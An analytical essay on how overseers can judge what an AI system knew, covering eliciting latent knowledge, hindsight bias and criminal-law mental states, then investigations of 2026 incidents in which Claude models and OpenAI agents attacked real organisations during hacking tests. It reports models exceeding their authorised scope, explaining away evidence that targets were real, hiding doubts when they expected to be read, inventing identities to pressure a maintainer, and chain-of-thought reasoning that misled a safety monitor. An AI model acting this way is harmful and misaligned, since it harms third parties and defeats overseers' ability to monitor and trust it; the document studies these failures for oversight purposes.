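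Training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the AI has computed into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both answer the simple questions correctly, so training can't distinguish them unless people mislabel a case, and then it favours the simulator, which copies their mistake. When tampering is undetectable, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone, and the simulator outputs that it is still there.

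A finding that the system did not know about a hazard is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose engineers train a reporter for the planner, and the reporter answers that valve 7 is not leaking. If the reporter is a direct translator, the planner has no internal representation of the leak, which is strong evidence that it did not know. If the reporter is a human simulator, the answer shows only that an engineer reading the same files would have missed the leak.

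An overseer with extra information can try to find out which reporter it has, for example by giving copies of the planner a gas reading that the engineers who labelled the training cases never saw. A direct translator should then report the leak, while a simulator of those engineers should not. But the test fails if the reporter simulates a person who has seen every available reading. The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault report, later considered several proposals that rely on additional sensors or experiments, and gave counterexamples that it thought would defeat each one.

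Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method the group had considered, it could describe a model that would answer plain questions wrongly despite having the knowledge to answer them correctly. The document did not claim that such models would arise in practice. The group's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* again seeks to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

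Researchers have also built versions in which they know the truth. One dataset in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) represents the vault as a list in the programming language Python. Short programs may remove an object called "Diamond" from the list, and several printed messages serve as the cameras. The researchers created the mismatches between messages and reality by hand. As at valve 7, they can score a detection method only because they already know the right answer.

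### Hazards nobody has thought of

An overseer can check whether the planner is unaware of a hazard only if the overseer has thought of that hazard itself. This limits all three of its advantages, because it cannot compare the planner's output with facts it has never considered, write clues about them, or recognise such clues in the record. In the earlier example of the pressure fault, it might mistake the dips in the pressure log for noise and certify that the planner received no sign of danger.

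The proof has the same limitation. To show that a hazard is independent of the planner's input, the overseer has to specify the hazard. It cannot test a general statement such as "the planner knows of no danger that we have missed."

A good record of reporting cannot show whether the planner reports every hazard or only those the overseer can check. Suppose that the planner has reported all 50 of the hazards the overseer later confirmed. Both policies fit this record equally well, however long it grows. Dai raised the general form of this problem with Christiano and suggested that the probability of the selective policy might remain close to 50%. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and added that a selective process becomes catastrophic only once it works to push things off course. The selective policy may well deserve a low probability at the outset, but the 50 reports give no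 reason to lower it.

An AI can also be partly aware of an unfamiliar hazard. Christiano and colleagues note that an AI with no idea that an adversary might exist could not defend anyone against it. They think the AI is more likely to be able to reason about adversaries in general without foreseeing any particular attack. Similarly, a planner that tests the air before every weld allows for leaks it does not know about. The overseer can verify that it does this without having to identify any leak.

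### Hindsight bias

Knowing the answer can also distort the overseer's judgement. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. After an explosion at valve 7, the entry "V-007: slight seepage" stands out in the maintenance log, even though dozens of the other entries in the 400-entry log looked just as worrying beforehand.

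The error can reverse a verdict. Let v be the probability that a planner with this input would notice the leak. Suppose that a planner that notices it conceals it 10% of the time and otherwise always gives a warning. The probability that a planner which gave no warning was concealing the leak is then

```
P(concealing | no warning) = 0.1·v / (0.1·v + 1 − v)
```

If v is really 30%, the result is 4%. An overseer who finds the entry obvious in hindsight and sets v at 90% gets 47%. The planner's behaviour and the log are the same in both cases.

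The overseer can get a fairer estimate by giving the planner's exact input to engineers who have not heard about the leak and asking them to list the hazards. If three out of ten find the entry, 30% is a reasonable starting point. It may still be too high, because the engineers were looking for hazards while the planner was drawing up a schedule. Running copies of the planner on the original task avoids this difference. But if the copies give no warning, the overseer again has to work out whether they missed the leak or hid it.

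An overseer that uses a language model to judge how visible the clue was should leave the explosion out of the model's prompt. Telling the model to ignore the explosion would probably be less reliable, as Zhang's role-play results suggest.

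## False belief, avoided belief and disregard of risk in the 2026 Claude incidents

During security tests in 2026, four Claude models attacked the systems of real organisations. Their developer, Anthropic, had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The hazard was that the targets were real. Anthropic's investigators knew this when they read the records, and had to work out what the models had known at the time.

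A model in that position may be unaware of the hazard or hold a false belief about it. It may also suspect that a target is real and attack anyway, or find reasons to dismiss the suspicion. Criminal law has terms for such cases because courts often have to decide what a defendant knew.

### What criminal law counts as knowing

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US state legislatures, grades offenders by their state of mind. Nothing in it binds an AI system, but an overseer can borrow its distinctions. Take a welder working beside valve 7:

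- He is negligent about the gas if he does not notice the risk but should. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and missing it must be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.
- He is reckless if he is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it.
- He knows about the gas if he is aware of a high probability that it is there, unless he actually believes that it is not.

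Wilful blindness is close to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A welder is wilfully blind if he smells gas and switches off the detector to avoid seeing the reading.

The exception for actual belief matters most for the Claude incidents. Suppose the welder smells gas but tells himself that it is fresh paint. If he really believes this, he does not know about the gas, however poor his reasons, though he may be negligent. If he still thinks there may well be gas, he is reckless. So an overseer who reads "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning has to find out whether the model believed it.

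### The four incidents

All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed to crack the intended target in four runs, then attacked a real company with almost the same name and took user data | A real company that was part of the exercise |
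| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Possibly real at one point, otherwise simulated |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
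| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, then broke into an outside organisation's machine | Part of the exercise, with rare doubts |

In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic blamed the first three incidents mainly on the faulty test set-up and the false belief it produced. The models had been misinformed about the internet, and such exercises often include realistic detail, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that they had left the simulation. Anthropic also noted, cautiously, that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

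The July account already contained a detail that fits poorly with a simple false belief. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026, but the authorities and the date were both genuine.

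On 9 September, Anthropic revised its findings and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. It now found biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. This definition of recklessness is broader than the Code's because it includes a model that never noticed the risk. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

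### Evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise

The strongest sign of bias is that Mythos 5 interpreted the same tool results differently when it saw them in isolation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the original run, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of these results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the chain of thought clearly treated new evidence as real for only 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

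The 79% is a share of tool results, not Mythos 5's confidence that the internet was real or the share of runs in which it attacked. Two unrelated results in the same assessment are also about 79%. One is how often the early Opus 4.6 described its targets as built for the exercise, and the other is how often the later Mythos 5.1, when questioned at one point in the internal model's record, acknowledged that the systems were real.

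The comparison probably overstates the bias. The original had a legitimate reason for doubt that the fresh copies lacked, because its instructions said there was no internet access. It was also busy with a task, whereas the copies were answering a direct question. A fairer test would give the copies the instructions but none of Mythos 5's later decisions. However, hindsight bias cannot explain the copies' answers because, unlike the investigators, they did not know how the incident ended.

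Suppose that a model reasoning sincerely starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and that each result it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent results, it should put the chance that the internet is real at 56%, and after 14 at 99%. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. Their results were not independent, but a strong initial belief alone can hardly explain why it maintained for so long that it was in a simulation.

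If a model believes it is in a perfect replica of the internet, nothing it observes can count against that belief. Every result is equally likely whether the internet is real or a replica. Mythos 5 moved in this direction when it called its surroundings a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Such a replica would be extremely hard to build, so the model should have considered it very unlikely to begin with, but its training may have taught it otherwise. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and that this may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

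### Questioning Mythos 5 partway through

Anthropic also cut off the record of the run at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and collected the answers. At about action 70, shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero at about action 1,400, when the model published the package.

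These answers suggest that Mythos 5's state of mind changed during the run. It could recognise the danger when it chose the plan, and its chain of thought shows that it had considered the danger unprompted. By the time it carried out the plan, it may have believed that nothing was at stake. In the Code's terms, it could have been reckless at first and negligent later.

Summarization may explain some of the change. A long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, so the system twice summarized the earlier record. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. A summary might present "this is a simulation" as fact and omit the observations against it, and a different summary might restore the doubt. Anthropic notes these shifts but does not explain them.

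How investigators asked the question also affected Mythos 5's answers. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. A model that reported its belief should answer the same way in both cases. The difference is some evidence that Mythos 5 held back doubts when it expected people to read them, although it did not acknowledge possible harm in 73% of its private answers.

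Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The investigators then pointed out that it had promised not to take such a step against a real target. This gave it a reason to want a lower number but no new evidence about the target, and it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%.

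The model's activations gave weak evidence for the same conclusion. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's description treated it as real. The tool can invent things, and an overseer would need to know how often it does so for a model that has no doubt the environment is simulated. When the model answered the follow-up questions, the tool sometimes described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing out an argument for continuing.

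### Changing the evidence

If knowing that the targets were real would have made the model stop, then the attack suggests that it didn't know. The one-clue comparison can test whether that knowledge would have made it stop, and Anthropic ran a version of it. The investigators altered the earlier output to look more real or more artificial, restarted Mythos 5 from shortly before it committed to the malicious package, and let it continue for five turns.

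In about 11% of runs with the original evidence and in 88% with more realistic evidence, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with either version. In one run it described what it saw as either real or a very complete simulation, then added "proceeding regardless".

The premise therefore fails for Mythos 5 under ordinary doubt. The model attacked about as often when it mentioned the danger as when it did not, so the original attack is almost no evidence of whether it had the danger in mind. However, the 88% counts runs that mentioned the possibility, and a model that mentions a possibility may still think it unlikely.

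When the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Attacking when in doubt and stopping when certain fits the Code's account of recklessness better than its account of knowledge, and it also gives a model an incentive to stay in doubt.

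That motive raises the question of wilful blindness. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, even though its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency, which Anthropic considers an unlikely part of any such exercise. Five times it responded to signs that it was by noting that its next step would work either way, but none of those steps was harmful. Failing to check differs from deliberately avoiding the answer, though. Mythos 5 read the evidence and explained it away, and nothing in the record shows it refusing to look at evidence because of what it might reveal.

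Another experiment suggests that some of this disregard was closer to inattention. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How often Mythos 5 stopped depended on how recently it had read the reminder:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After three turns the reminder was still in the input, so the model could retrieve the information, but that information had become less active with each turn of the model's own work. An inquiry that finds a warning in a system's input should therefore record how much the system did between reading the warning and acting.

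All these replays are limited because they start from a record that already contains many of the model's questionable decisions, so a model may continue making similar decisions without weighing the evidence again. In longer replays, another Claude model also simulated the outside world's responses.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real. When Anthropic asked it at various points in the attack, it said so 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. It did not know that the company had not agreed to take part. It claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers, on the grounds that the exercise network could reach the company's site and the names matched.

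Replays confirm that permission was the important fact. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered runs. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67%). When the company's own system displayed a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

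Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 responded to the fact that made its actions wrong, so the argument from choice is stronger here. Because Opus 4.7 usually held back when it saw that it had no permission, its attack is evidence that it thought it had permission.

Whether Opus 4.7 was reckless in the Code's sense depends on whether it ever considered that it might not have permission. It raised the issue in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, which suggests that it did not. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the target being a real company unconnected with the exercise. But the question itself mentioned that possibility, so the answer does not show that the model had it in mind during the attack. When the investigators asked who exactly had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. Anthropic calls the model's conduct reckless,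 but by the Code's standard it looks like negligence, because the model could have worked out the truth by asking itself that question and never did.

### A model that tested its surroundings

After its target disappeared, the internal research model ran experiments and reasoned at length about whether the internet it could reach was real, so it was not wilfully blind. It still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies judged 66% of its observations to be evidence of a real system, while the original had judged 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model decided on a simulation 75% of the time, so its original conclusion was not a chance result.

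Some evidence did point to a simulation. A well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. A careful observer might have been puzzled too. But when the investigators later challenged the model, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real. Mythos 5 was much less willing to make such admissions.

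The September replays made it look more like luck that this model had stopped, which in July had seemed like good news about newer systems. When investigators restarted the model at the point where it had recognised a real company in the original run, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when the company name was made up, so recognition mattered. When the investigators wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, it backed off every time.

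If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each group of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions 68% of the time. If its decisions are instead correlated, so that a run that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The model behaved much better when the investigators told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns in every run restarted from the point where it found its target gone, and within ten turns in 40% of runs restarted from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real. A model that believes it must finish has a reason to favor whichever interpretation of the evidence lets it continue, and removing the pressure to finish may help more than supplying better evidence.

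The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the set-up blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run, without success. It never called its surroundings a simulation. In its reasoning, it usually treated the outside machines as part of the exercise, and it considered that they might belong to somebody else in only 1% of its reasoning steps, all at about the same point. Because it considered this and dismissed it, it had a false belief rather than being entirely unaware. Anthropic discovered this incident in August and has studied it less closely than the others.

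### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic made a mistake in its July verdict by relying on what the models wrote about their beliefs. One of its automated monitors, a language model that reads other models' records and flags dangerous behaviour, would have made the same mistake. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the incidents, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results.

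Removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. When it saw only the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. An overseer should therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. A large difference between the two versions means that the system's account of its situation makes its actions look much more acceptable.

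A model that writes "this target is real and out of bounds" has at least considered that fact. If it writes "this is a simulation" instead, it may believe that, or it may be writing it because the claim allows it to continue.

### Agents that recognised what they were doing

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, provides a contrast. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part while working on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining records of the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

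The agents knew that Hugging Face was real. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the benchmark's designers had intended it. One agent noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part, but such concerns seldom changed what the agents did.

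This behaviour can be explained without assuming that the agents read the evidence in a biased way. They had the relevant facts but gave them too little weight, so better information would probably not have stopped them, though it sometimes did stop agents in the Claude incidents. In both cases, agents tended to go wrong after they could not complete their task as intended.

The finding rests on a limited reading of the transcripts. The investigators had about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long, but ran the classifiers that looked for awareness of wrongdoing on only 10–30. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used a shared message board central to the attack, so they provide little evidence about the many other agents in the same experiments.

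Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with small gaps in most transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI analysts, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

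The investigators also could not question or replay the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. This matters less than it would if the agents had claimed innocence, because their written admissions can provide most of the evidence. However, the investigators cannot say how common such admissions were across the whole attack.

### The British test of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 attempted another attack in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes the reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. The model was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it,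 but the attack did not succeed.

AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after being repeatedly informed that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway. This behavior is harder to excuse than the package incident, where a plain statement that the host was real had stopped the model from taking its original route. The finding suggests that moving from doubt to certainty about whether a target is real changes behavior less reliably than Anthropic's September replays implied.

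A person who received and accepted such information would know, by the Code's definition, that the target was real. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 accepted it. According to Kumari, AISI also found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning to justify its actions. Experiments by Slocum and his co-authors showed that models do not always accept a fact that appears in their input. But a model that acknowledges a risk to a real person and continues is at least reckless, whatever it believes about the details.

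### Better training or better recognition of tests

In Anthropic's October replays, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of runs started from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0–13%. The September assessment had found similar gaps between models in newly built simulations. The table gives results for five of the models in that assessment. The first results column covers an exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and the second covers tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the limits of its test environment.

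| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to cross the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 (older) | 21% | 56% |

Newer models may do better because developers trained them better, or because they recognise that they are being tested. Some of the evidence for better training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks that reward a model for accepting failure and respecting limits. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained without these tasks, scored about 4.1. Anthropic left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now considers this a mistake.

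Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which complicates the comparison. In every harmful run of the out-of-bounds exercise, the models had correctly claimed that something about the situation was fake. A model that would never touch a real system might therefore look worse in a simulation than it is. But a model might also recognise that it is being assessed and behave better than it would unobserved. The training experiment also used simulated scenarios, so it does not separate these possibilities.

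Replays of the real incidents help a little because the models were about to attack real systems, although much of each record came from the exercise itself. Anthropic restarted several models just before the harmful decisions in three of the records. Mythos 5.1 declined to go on in about 75–85% of runs on each record. Opus 5 declined in all runs on Mythos 5's record, about half on Opus 4.7's and almost none on the internal model's. The exercise material could still have revealed the test, so Mythos 5.1's consistency is weak evidence that its improvement does not depend entirely on recognizing an artificial environment, and Opus 5's uneven results are less reassuring.

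These comparisons are probably too favourable to the other models. Each record exists because one model did something harmful in that situation, so the comparison is biased against that model. The others also have to continue a history they did not write, and may be more likely to depart from it. In the September replays, each of the three models involved in the original incidents had the lowest or nearly the lowest rate of declining on its own record. These effects may also explain part of the gap between 83% and 0–13%.

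Anthropic was also judging its own models, and it chose the questions, the edits to the records and the automated graders that classified most of the answers. It had a commercial interest in saying that newer products had largely overcome the problem. However, it withdrew its more lenient verdict and released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. The September assessment appeared before METR reported its findings.
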